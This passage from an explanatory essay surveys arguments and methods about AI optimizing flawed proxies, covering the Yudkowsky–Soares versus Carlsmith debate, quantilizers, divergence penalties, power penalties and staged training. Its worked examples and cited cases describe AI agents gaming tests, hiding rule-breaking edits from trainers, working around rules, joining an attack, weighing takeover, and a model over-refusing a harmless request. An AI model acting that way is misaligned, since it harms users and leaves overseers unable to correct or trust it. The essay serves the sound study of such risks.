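2. The best option for almost any goal tends to be an extreme one.
3. The AI's goals will not be exactly what its developers intended. Odd behaviour in today's AIs is evidence of this, even if it is rare.
4. When an AI pushes such goals to an extreme, the result is worthless to people.
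5. The AI will be able to get what it most wants, even if people try to prevent it.

"Extreme" can mean either that an option is unlike earlier ones or that it has an extreme proxy score. The comparison with food shows only that new technology creates options that are extreme in the first sense. To argue that an agent will pick options with extreme proxy scores, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the theorem that a linear goal reaches its maximum at a corner, and they say that something similar tends to hold for other goals in practice. Carlsmith calls this support, and Russell's remark about unconstrained variables, "notably insufficient". The best option can lie well away from the corners when the limits are rounded or the proxy is curved, as the polishing example showed.

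In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky also makes the claim about A0 and A1 in different words. He expects training to get some parts of the goal roughly right over the cases it covers, while the maximum outside those cases lies far from where developers hoped it would be. He doesn't expect an AI that shares nearly all human values and lacks only music and freedom.

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument that the result would be worthless, rather than merely worse than it could have been. If the AI searches a vast set of options, an option's maximal score on a slightly wrong goal may give no information about its score on the right one. In that case, the chosen option is about as good for people as a random one.

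Kwa and colleagues' theorem gives a similar result when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the goal. When the options were drafts, doing no better than random meant only a mediocre answer. If the options are all the ways to arrange the matter in a galaxy, the average option has no living things in it, so widening the options can make a result no better than random much worse. But the theorem applies only under its assumptions about errors, and nobody has measured how the errors in a trained AI's goals behave on this scale. If an AI learned most of what people care about, its errors would probably not be independent of human values.

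Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models trained to write flawed code also began to praise Nazis and behave badly in other ways. This suggests that such models have something like a single internal direction for good and bad behaviour, which developers might be able to use. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as minor good news. But they doubt that the world would turn out well if a superintelligence pushed hard in that direction, because it might, for instance, give too much weight to what society currently approves of.

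A small example on the same page shows how a learned idea of goodness can be wrong. Llama 2, an older language model, refused to explain how to gut a fish, treating the request as unethical. The mismatch is real but concerns a single request, and it doesn't show what would happen if a far more capable AI optimized the same idea.

### Unfamiliar cats and the most cat-like image

Carlsmith published his reply on 12 November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He agrees that AIs may well end up with strange motives, and he accepts for the sake of argument that a slightly wrong long-term goal, optimized hard enough, would ruin the future. But he thinks developers can aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself to outside computers. He argues that such refusals can work even if the AI's motives are somewhat wrong.

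Carlsmith explains this with two tasks. In one, a system picks out the cats from a set of unfamiliar photographs. In the other, it produces the most cat-like image possible. A system whose idea of a cat differs slightly from ours can do well at the first task, because most photographs either clearly show a cat or clearly don't. It may do badly at the second, because searching for the highest-scoring image leads to images where its idea of a cat is most mistaken. Refusing forbidden options looks more like the first task, because the AI considers the available actions, identifies the ones that fit its instructions, and chooses one of those.

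He adds that an AI chatbot asked for the most cat-like image draws a fairly ordinary cat. He treats this as weak evidence, since a better test would search directly for the image that gets the highest score from the network.

The comparison with recognition leaves out what the AI does after sorting its options. In the discussion after Joe Carlsmith's December 2025 talk on the essay, a questioner pointed out that image classifiers learn but don't search, while a more capable AI may search hard through its possible actions. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason to worry.

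Some made-up numbers show how much the search matters. Suppose an AI can think of 10,000 plans, 1,000 of them harmful. Its filter passes every harmless plan and catches each harmful one with 99.9% probability. On average, one harmful plan gets through. Suppose also that every harmful plan scores higher on the proxy than every harmless one.

| How the AI chooses among the plans that pass | Chance that it picks a harmful plan |
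|---|---|
| At random | About 1 in 9,000 |
| By highest proxy score | 63% |

The filter is equally good in both cases. The AI maximizes something other than a property of the filter, and that is enough to find the filter's mistakes.

Both sides can dispute the example's numbers. If harmful plans had the same range of proxy scores as harmless ones, choosing by score would be no riskier than choosing at random. The example also treats the filter's mistakes as independent. An AI that understands why it shouldn't resist shutdown would probably reject nearly all plans that involve doing so, while one that has only memorized examples might miss many at once. Carlsmith's argument depends on the filter staying accurate while the AI searches hard for ways to achieve a goal, and nobody has tested this on an AI capable of taking over.

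### Rules that nobody maximizes

Carlsmith also expects the objection that an AI that picks its top-ranked option might treat honesty or obedience as a score too, and push it to an extreme. He answers that people don't usually follow rules this way. An honest person rejects lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action. They also don't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, and may refuse to tell one lie now even if this leads them to tell five later.

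A rule of this kind can work even if the AI has learned it slightly wrong. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some odd statement counts as a lie and still both be reliably honest in ordinary life. If one is also honest in an unusual situation, the other probably will be too, though their different concepts make this less certain.

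Even if an AI did maximize schmonesty, it might behave strangely without being dangerous. The most "schmonest" action might be to answer every question with a list of 400 qualifications, which doesn't require control of the world. By contrast, power helps with almost any goal about the distant future. Carlsmith argues that the usual case for disaster combines an odd maximum with a reason to seek power, and that a rule about the AI's own actions provides only the odd maximum.

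A well-known experiment that *IABIED Book Review* describes fits this distinction. Researchers trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. It had learned the wrong goal, but the failure did no harm. (The AI's controls had not changed either, so this was a change of inputs.)

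Carlsmith limits this defence in a footnote. If a rule is meant to restrain an AI that is also pursuing some long-term goal, mistakes in the rule are dangerous after all, because the AI may exploit them. He would prefer the AI to pursue long-term goals only because its instructions tell it to. A fault in its instruction-following might then also weaken its pursuit of the goal, making the AI less useful rather than more dangerous.

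### The nearest option that a rule misses

The problem of an AI working around its rules is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When a rule removes an agent's best option, an agent with the same goal takes the best option that the rule doesn't cover, which may be nearly as harmful. Bostrom's smile example includes a case of this. According to a summary published by the IEET, the programmers might tell the AI to make people smile without interfering with their facial muscles. The AI could then stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

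The company in the ratings example could have the same trouble. Suppose the assistant has these options:

| Option | Rating score | Real help |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the ratings database | 100 | −20 |
| Persuade an administrator to edit it | 95 | −20 |
| Delete the accounts of users who give low ratings | 60 | −30 |
| Give a correct and clear answer | 8 | 8 |

If the company forbids the assistant to edit the database, the assistant persuades an administrator. If the company forbids that too, the assistant deletes accounts, which is worse for users than what it did before. It goes back to giving clear answers only after a third rule forbids deleting accounts, and only until it finds a fifth option. One broad rule, such as "raise ratings only by helping users", would cover all three harmful options, but it works only if the assistant understands "helping" much as the company does and cares about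 the rule.

The coding agents in ImpossibleBench showed the same problem on a small scale. Making tests read-only did less to stop models that knew other ways to cheat, and more skilled agents tend to know more such ways.

Carlsmith accepts that this problem is real for any AI that pursues long-term results, even one with excellent moral principles. If the AI had enough ways to take over the world, it could look for one that involved no lying, theft or other forbidden act. In his talk, Carlsmith said that developers would have to block enough of the nearby routes, and that he wasn't sure this would be very hard. He thinks people can foresee the most important kinds of bad behaviour, and that other AIs could help to find gaps in the rules. His critics expect a superintelligent AI to find routes that nobody foresaw. Both are predictions about how well developers can anticipate the routes an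 AI would find, and the results so far come from much weaker systems.

### Wanting a different world and disobeying

The comparison with contraception suggests that new technology will show what an AI really wants. In a footnote, Carlsmith replies that this might reveal only that the AI's favourite world differs from ours, not that the AI would disobey to bring that world about. For example, a person may prefer a society with no taxes and still pay their taxes.

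Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in a passage of their book that Carlsmith quotes, that if an AI has a large mixture of preferences, at least one of them probably has no natural limit. The AI could then always do slightly better by its own standards with a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith objects that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but not necessarily a sufficient one. The AI would also weigh how satisfied it is without a takeover, how much it dislikes the necessary actions, and how bad it would be to try and fail.

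Suppose the assistant scores 8 from ordinary work and 100 from a successful takeover. If a failed attempt scores 0 and the assistant has no objection to trying, it tries whenever its chance of success is above 8%. The table adds a dislike of breaking rules, worth 50 points, and then a penalty for failure.

| What the assistant cares about | Chance of success needed before it tries |
|---|---|
| Only the score from work or takeover | 8% |
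| Also loses 50 points for breaking rules | 58% |
| Also loses another 100 points if it fails | 79% |

Carlsmith is therefore right that a preference for more resources doesn't settle what the AI will do. But power raises the chance of success, and a sufficiently powerful AI would pass all three thresholds. At that point the fear of failure would no longer matter, and only the dislike of breaking rules would hold the assistant back. That dislike would have to be worth more than 92 points, or more than 192 if the assistant later found an option worth 200.

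Carlsmith thinks it would probably be a mistake for a developer to respond by making the rule absolute, so that no gain could outweigh it. Almost any action carries some tiny chance of breaking a rule, and an AI with an absolute rule could become obsessed with reducing that chance. It might also face a situation in which every option breaks some rule. He therefore favours rules with limited weight, enough to constrain the AI without making it useless. As the AI's options grow, however, a forbidden option may offer a gain large enough to outweigh a rule of fixed weight.

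He acknowledges that his argument is strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, which can't take over easily. He hopes these AIs will help people work out how to make later ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss an AI that could take over easily. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference, and neither side can yet show how long the intermediate period would last.

### Why long tasks need strong search

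Building AIs that don't pursue long-term goals might avoid these problems, but MIRI argues that companies won't do this, because the most valuable work takes a long time and things go wrong along the way. An AI that runs a large engineering project has to anticipate problems, change its plans and keep going. MIRI compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win but changes its moves at once when an opponent blocks them.

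The same ability helps an AI get around a rule. A good project manager whose supplier goes bankrupt looks for another one. If a safety rule delays the project, an AI that treats the rule as just another obstacle will look for a way around it too. MIRI concludes that many goals are safe to give a weak AI but dangerous to give a highly capable one.

Carlsmith accepts that some AIs will need to pursue results over months or years, and that rules make this harder, since an AI that has to earn money legally has fewer ways to do so. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the whole future of the universe. Customers also want AIs that follow instructions, including the instruction to obey the law. An AI could pursue a long-term result because its instructions require it, and stop when they change.

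The chess comparison supports MIRI only in part. Stockfish plays relentlessly to win, but it can't look for a way around the rules because its designers gave it a fixed list of legal moves. Developers can't list every allowed action in an engineering project. The example doesn't show whether training can teach an AI to treat a rule as part of the task rather than as an obstacle to it.

### Small differences between people

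Carlsmith also applies the argument to humans. If small differences in goals lead to disaster under extreme optimization, the differences between any two people should be enough to cause one, as should the differences between one person at 20 and at 50. An ordinary, kind person with unlimited power would then create a world that almost everyone else considered worthless.

Carlsmith finds this hard to believe but doesn't treat it as a refutation. AIs are likely to differ from people far more than people differ from each other, so the danger could be real for AIs even if it is slight for humans. He also says that if the argument does make worrying predictions about humans, we should worry about humans more.

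The questioner at Carlsmith's talk who raised the point about search was willing to accept the prediction. Two people may agree about nearly everything in daily life because they face the same ordinary choices. But if each could search every possible future for the best one, they might pick very strange futures and strongly disagree about them. No human has ever had that kind of power, so the objection and the reply both rely on intuitions, and our confidence that a kind person would use it well rests on cases with far fewer options.

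Carlsmith lists some goals that seem to be exceptions. If someone mainly wants to prevent suffering, a small error in the rest of their values may not matter much to other people who mainly want that too. A goal that gives real weight to what other people want also protects those people to some extent. But this second exception may only move the problem to the AI's idea of what people want, which would have to be correct enough.

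### How far the AI has to generalize

The supplement says that a superintelligent AI will constantly be in situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test it at its new level of ability before widening its options. This approach is related to training in stages. In his talk, he compared it to getting to know a digital copy of a human brain well before giving it an important job. Giving the copy an intelligence-enhancing drug on its first day would be unwise, he said.

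Another questioner answered with a situation based on *AI 2027*. An AI that does nearly all of a company's research has just invented a new AI that works differently and learns from much less data. China stole the company's current AI two months ago, so the company has two months to get the new system working. The managers want a million copies of the new system in charge of research as soon as possible. The company is changing the system, its abilities and its options all at once, with little time to test anything.

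Carlsmith replied that a fundamentally new kind of AI would be a good reason to fear that old safety methods will fail, but he usually imagines AIs built in roughly the same way as today's. The premise that "practically every choice becomes extreme" therefore depends partly on how companies behave. An AI could reach the same final set of options gradually, with tests along the way, or in a few weeks during a race.

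### Plans that fool the planner

Alex Turner, first author on the POWER paper, disputes the step in which the agent finds a proxy extreme and chooses it. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), he argues that values influence how an agent plans but aren't scores that it tries to maximize. For example, someone who likes candy will buy and eat it without searching for whatever sight or thought would most excite the candy-related parts of their brain.

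He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If the son wants to do whatever she would judge to be hard work, he gains from any plan that deceives her, so her judgment has to be right about every plan he could think of. If he instead wants to work hard, he gains nothing from a plan that only looks like hard work, so her judgment doesn't have to be perfect.

Turner applies the same idea to an AI that wants to make diamonds. Some very strange plans might lead the AI to expect far more diamonds than they would produce. An AI that can think about its own thinking can predict that searching for such plans would yield few real diamonds, so it looks for better ways to make diamonds instead. It may still misjudge some plans, but it doesn't search for the ones it would overestimate most.

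Turner also imagines Soares objecting that getting smarter is much like considering more options, so the problem should return as the AI improves. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds would avoid becoming "smarter" in any way that made it deceive itself.

This protects the AI's goal from the AI's own mistakes, but people can still be harmed if the goal itself is bad. An assistant that wants to help users has a reason not to fool itself about whether it is helping. An assistant that wants a high number in the ratings database can get it by editing the database, without fooling itself. Turner accepts that an AI that wants paperclips would make plans that are bad for people, but treats this as a separate problem. His argument is therefore most useful if training has already produced roughly the right goal and the remaining worry is that the AI imperfectly recognizes what satisfies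 it.

It also assumes that an AI can tell which lines of thought would mislead it without following them. Turner's essay sketches a planning program, which he describes as preliminary. The program proposes five changes to a plan, accepts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements. It is still searching for a higher predicted number. Whether it ends with a plan whose predicted number is falsely high depends on which changes it proposes, and a more capable program would propose more of them. Nobody has shown that an AI's ability to notice misleading plans grows as fast as its ability to invent them.

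### Whether rule-like motives survive

An AI whose values at first only influence its plans may not stay that way. A commenter on Turner's essay imagines the hard-working child moving to a tropical island to live with his grandmother, who never disciplines him. His classes are now online, and most of the habits that kept him working no longer apply. He can still do well if he recognizes that he values hard work, makes it an explicit goal and plans how to avoid new distractions.

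The commenter expects a maturing AI to work out what each of its values is for, then combine them into a single consistent goal. That goal might differ greatly from the original values, as when a kind person becomes a strict utilitarian and decides that the ordinary rules against harming people no longer apply. The AI could then maximize the new goal, and Goodhart's law would apply again.

Another commenter doubts that this is common. Children who learn not to kill and to be good friends rarely abandon these values when they take an interest in philosophy. Even people who call themselves utilitarians mostly make everyday decisions as they did before. This is reasonable evidence about people, but people can't rewrite their own minds and they live among others who punish serious violations, whereas an AI that had escaped human control would have neither limit.

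Commenters on Carlsmith's essay raise a different doubt, about how training produces rules. One argues that developers mostly reward AIs for results, so an AI's main planning ability will aim at results, and its rules will stay separate from that planning and be worked around once the AI is capable enough. People may keep to rules because they care about what kind of person they are, and current training may not give an AI a similar motive.

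The Hugging Face incident gives some support to this worry. Hundreds of agents joined the attack, though METR found none that had concluded the attack was within its task. But at least one agent did not join, and some models in ImpossibleBench often flagged impossible tasks instead of cheating. Rules affect what current AIs choose, but not reliably. These cases can't show whether training could make this effect strong enough for an AI with far better options.

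An audience member at Carlsmith's talk thought that AIs might gradually become disobedient even if training succeeded at first. An obedient AI lets people change its values, but one of those changes might accidentally make it disobedient, and it would then not let them change it back. If each update had a 1% chance of causing this, about half of AIs would still be obedient after 69 updates. Carlsmith replied that people and obedient AIs could work to counteract this. That would help if they noticed each failure early enough to repair it, or switched back to the last obedient version before the disobedient one could stop them.

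## Choice rules and training methods that tolerate a wider set

An AI's learned rules may stop constraining it once its options are good enough, so researchers have also looked for methods that limit the harm even if the proxy stays wrong. An agent could choose less greedily, stay close to behaviour that people already know, or be penalised for gaining power. Developers could widen its options slowly enough for training to keep up.

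### Sampling from a trusted distribution

An agent that always takes the highest-rated option can go wrong because of a single large error in the proxy. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, the probability that a trusted source, such as a human worker, would take each action. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from the actions in that fraction, in proportion to their base probabilities.

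Suppose the ratings assistant uses the company's support staff as its base. The staff give a vague answer in 30% of conversations, a correct one in 60% and a clear one in 9.9%. In the remaining 0.1%, someone edits the ratings database.

| q | Chance of editing the database | Average help to users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the staff) | 0.1% | 4.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 6.34 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 7.72 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 5.20 |
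| 0.001 | 100% | −20 |

With q = 0.1, the assistant keeps only the clear answers and the edits, which together make up 10% of what the staff do. It then helps users much more than the staff do. As q shrinks, the edits become more likely, until they are the only actions left. A developer can't observe the last column, so choosing q takes some guesswork.

The quantilizer does come with a limit on harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops some actions and multiplies the probability of the rest by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) be the hidden harm of an action, meaning harm that the proxy doesn't count, and suppose it is never negative. Then

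Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base's. If each edit does one unit of harm, the staff do 0.001 units per conversation on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 0.01. The assistant in the table reaches this limit because all the harmful actions are in the top tenth. According to MIRI, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep harm this low.

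If the staff never edit the database, D(a) is zero for the edit, and so is Q(a). The assistant then never makes the edit, however high its rating and however small q is. Giving the assistant database access does not change what it does, because it still chooses only among things the staff do. But the same rule excludes good new options. If the assistant gained a way to solve users' problems outright, with a rating of 200 and a value of 50, it would not use that method unless some of the staff already did.

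*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee entails this loss. If a strategy gives any probability to an action that the base never takes, there is no limit on the harm it might do, because the base provides no evidence about that action. When actions vary continuously, the guarantee also requires choosing at random, because each exact action has a base probability of zero. An agent that adds a bonus for typical behaviour to each action's proxy score and always takes the action with the highest total therefore has no guarantee.

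### Where the limit on harm weakens

The proof fails if the base also does good that the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose the staff do one unit of hidden good in 90% of conversations and nine units of hidden harm in the other 10%, so their hidden effects average zero. If the harmful tenth has the highest ratings, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does nine units of harm every time. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to this case, with a weaker limit that depends on how large the hidden benefits can be. If the possible hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only an exact copy of the base has any guarantee.

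Repeated choices also weaken the limit. If an agent quantilizes three actions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can be up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. A harmful sequence that the staff carry out once in 1,000 attempts could then happen every time. Quantilizing once over complete plans would keep the factor at 10, but the agent would need a base distribution over them.

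Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. In one task, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which the designer wanted a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only on the proxy did badly on the real goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better.

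In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than a plain imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theorem gave a guarantee. The networks only approximated a true quantilizer, and a small q leaves few examples to learn from (about 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations at q = 0.01).

*Satisficing*, a simpler way to be less greedy, means accepting any option above a threshold. This would not protect the ratings, since the edit passes any threshold that the clear answer passes. A satisficer might also build a second agent that maximizes, since that is an effective way to pass the threshold. A quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. That protection would weaken in a workplace where people routinely hand their tasks to AI agents.

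### Finding a base that deserves trust

Nobody can write down the probability of every action a good worker might take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* instead suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would do the task. Drawing ten answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, which is best-of-n sampling with n = 10, then behaves much like a quantilizer with q = 0.1. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n drawn, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its base probability. This gives best-of-n a limit on harm similar to a quantilizer's.

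The essay argues that this probably gains little. A quantilizer outperforms its base distribution only by taking actions that are rare under it, but people trust the base distribution because of its common actions. A model asked for extraordinary work might imitate an exceptionally capable biologist, or a deceptive AI that pretends to be one. Quantilizing also takes more computation as q shrinks, since each halving of q doubles the number of drafts needed. Finding a one-in-a-million plan takes about a million drafts.

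A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the models they sample from. The commenter worries more that the base distribution itself may be unsafe. This worry is greater when the base is copied from AI agents than from human staff. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a base distribution copied from them would make the quantilizer's limit on harm useless.

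### Staying close to known behaviour

A quantilizer caps how much more often than the base an agent can take each action. Developers can instead let the agent depart from a base policy but subtract points for doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues work out how large this penalty needs to be. They define a proxy by its correlation r with the goal over the states and actions that occur under the base policy, and require r to be positive. They then prove that

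gain in the goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy departs from the base. For each state and action, we divide how often the new policy visits that state and takes that action by how often the base does. χ² is the average of this ratio under the new policy, minus 1.

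The inequality holds because the proxy equals r times the goal plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the goal under the base. A departure of size χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any further gain in the proxy has to come from the goal.

Suppose the support staff have no database access and give the vague answer 30% of the time, the correct one 60% and the clear one 10%. The correlation between ratings and real help is then 0.997. An assistant that always gives the clear answer does so ten times as often as the staff, so χ² is 9. The inequality guarantees that average help rises by at least 2.94, and it rises by 3, from 5 to 8.

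For the database edit, the ratio divides by zero and χ² is infinite. The guarantee wouldn't cover the edit, and the penalty keeps the assistant from making it. As with the quantilizer, the penalty rules out every new option, good or bad. If the staff do edit the database once in 1,000 conversations, the correlation drops from 0.997 to 0.12, so a single rare action can remove most of the guarantee. Developers also have to estimate r even though they can't observe the goal.

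### States as well as actions

Chatbot developers commonly penalize the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and those of the original model. This penalty compares actions but ignores the states they lead to. Suppose an assistant is compared with staff who open an administrator's panel once in 1,000 sessions. The assistant opens it every time, then acts exactly as the staff would there. Its behaviour differs from theirs at only one step, but it spends nearly all its time in a panel they almost never open.

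Laidlaw and colleagues show this with the simulated diabetes patient. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar eventually moves far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the goal. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers once, but they differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

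The table gives the true reward in their experiments, where higher is better and each row has its own units.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
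| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, the patient's health is now the goal and the cost of insulin is the proxy, which reverses Pan and colleagues' version. In the tomato task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

With the χ² penalty, every agent beat its base policy, but the gains varied widely. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the agents made up about 85% of the difference between the base policy and training on the goal itself. In the epidemic task, they made up only about 11%, perhaps because the best policies there differ greatly from the base policy. These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which developers can't measure in practice.

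### Preparing for the worst goal that fits

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further by considering every goal that has the given correlation with the proxy under the base. It trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these goals. If g is the gain in the proxy, in the same units as before, the guaranteed gain in the goal becomes

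r × g − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²))

For the assistant that always gives the clear answer, this raises the guarantee from 2.94 to 3, the actual gain. The two match only because the example has so few options that almost no other goal fits.

In five environments, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. One version assumes the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time. This assumption rules out some implausible worst cases, but that version did worse when the goal included features missing from its training.

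The paper also found that agents trained with the original method still visited states and actions that the base never did. The penalty for such visits is infinite in theory, but a neural network has to estimate it, and the network had too little training. More training made the visits much rarer. The paper reports their frequency separately and excludes runs with these visits from the worst-case scores. The scores therefore don't measure how the agents handle entirely new options, which matter most when an AI gains power.

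### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues prove that if ratings have a heavy tail under the base model, an assistant can achieve an arbitrarily high average rating with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. For example, suppose the chance that an answer's rating error exceeds t is 1/t³, for any t of at least 1, and the assistant copies the base model 99% of the time and otherwise gives an answer with an error above 1,000. Those errors average 1,500, so the assistant's average rating rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15.

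The assistant can get the same 15 points by giving a response with an error above one million once in every 100,000 answers. This lowers the KL divergence to about 0.0003. Almost all its answers are then ordinary ones from the base model, so users gain essentially nothing from the higher average rating.

The penalty fails because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between how often the assistant gives an answer and how often the base does. The second strategy makes its chosen answers far more common than under the base, but the logarithm grows slowly, and the assistant gives these answers less often than before. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so in this example √χ² rises from about 316 to 10,000 and the penalty works. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness over visited states, so penalizing states instead of actions would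 not be enough.

Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A bounded reward would also prevent this kind of failure, but it can create new problems. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to care about gains or losses beyond the bound. A bound also would not stop an agent that faces no other penalty from editing the ratings. If the company capped ratings at 10, editing them would still score higher (10) than giving the clear answer (8).

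### Penalizing gains in power

Both of these methods need a base policy. *Attainable utility preservation*, from a 2020 paper by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, instead compares each action with doing nothing. The agent keeps a list of auxiliary goals and loses points when an action changes how well it could achieve them:

adjusted score = U(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

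Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum measures ability across many goals, much as POWER does. Because the formula uses absolute values, the agent loses points for reducing its abilities as well as for increasing them.

Suppose the ratings assistant has three auxiliary goals and could get 5 on each by doing nothing. The database edit lowers one goal's value to 1 by ruining records that goal needs, and raises another's to 9 by giving the assistant control. The sizes of the two changes add up to 8. A new option, building a searchable help page for users, raises one value from 5 to 6.

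| Option | Rating | Total change in ability | Adjusted score with λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a correct and clear answer | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Build a help page | 12 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Edit the ratings database | 100 | 8 | −6.7 |

The penalty stops the edit, but it also stops the help page. The assistant prefers the clear answer to the edit only if λ is above 172.5, and it prefers the help page to the clear answer only if λ is below 60, so no single value achieves both. If the edit had a rating of 1,000, λ would have to be above 1,860 to stop it, so a penalty that is strong enough for the current options may be too weak for later ones.

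Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, an ordinary agent on its way to a goal pushed a box into a corner, where it could never be moved again. An agent with the penalty took a longer route that kept the box movable. The auxiliary goals could be random, so designers don't need to know what they want to protect. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then used the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

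The formula sets no limit on hidden harm, because some harmful actions barely change an agent's abilities and so receive only a small penalty. An agent might also get a second program to make the edit while its own measured abilities stay the same. And the penalty applies only to changes the agent causes. When the company grants database access, the assistant has that access even if it does nothing, so it loses no points for the new power.

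### Widening the set in stages

Training in stages lets an AI use new options only after developers have tested them. If they raise its skill and widen its access at separate times, a failed test has fewer possible causes.

The company could first give the assistant a mock ratings database and penalize any edits. It could then give the assistant read-only access to the real database, then permission to edit a few backed-up records, and finally full access. At each stage, training covers some options that were missing before. If each of those options comes up often enough and the proxy's average error is low, the earlier bound on the worst error applies to them too.

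Penalties during a stage work only if trainers notice the edits. Suppose an edit scores 100 if nobody notices it and −P if someone does, while a clear answer scores 8. If trainers catch 90% of edits, any P above about 2.2 makes editing the worse choice on average. P has to be above 84 if they catch half, and above 9,100 if they catch 1%. The assistant may also learn to hide its edits instead of avoiding them.

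Some results are too hard for people to judge. A trainer can see that a rating has changed, but may not be able to tell whether a large program contains a hidden weakness or whether a business strategy will do harm ten years later. Other options are too dangerous to try. Developers can't give an AI a real chance to take over the world and then retrain it if it accepts. They can simulate the chance, but a capable AI may recognize the simulation and behave well only when it does.

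Carlsmith accepts that an AI's motives have to carry over safely on what he calls "the first safety-critical try". He thinks this is harder if the motives are unlike human ones, because people find it harder to predict what such an AI will do in a new case. Widening an AI's options in stages can make that first try a smaller step, since the new options may resemble ones the AI has already handled well. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down chances to take power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives. If people have to do so, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

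The plan also assumes that developers can make an AI more skilled without adding dangerous options. This is difficult because skill itself makes options available, as when OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet on their own. A test that was safe for a weaker model had become dangerous, though no one had deliberately changed the access it allowed. Developers would therefore have to recheck the isolation each time they made the AI more capable.

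Stages can be combined with a quantilizer or a penalty for leaving the base policy. After each stage, the behaviour that passed the tests becomes part of the new base, so the AI can gradually adopt good options that no human worker ever used. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes a similar scheme in which a model learns from its own outputs and its standard for ordinary good work rises over time. The essay's author replies that a smooth path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous AI. The limits on harm also multiply across rounds, so with q = 0.1, each new base can do up to ten times as much hidden harm as the last, unless people find and remove the harmful behaviour before it becomes part of the base.
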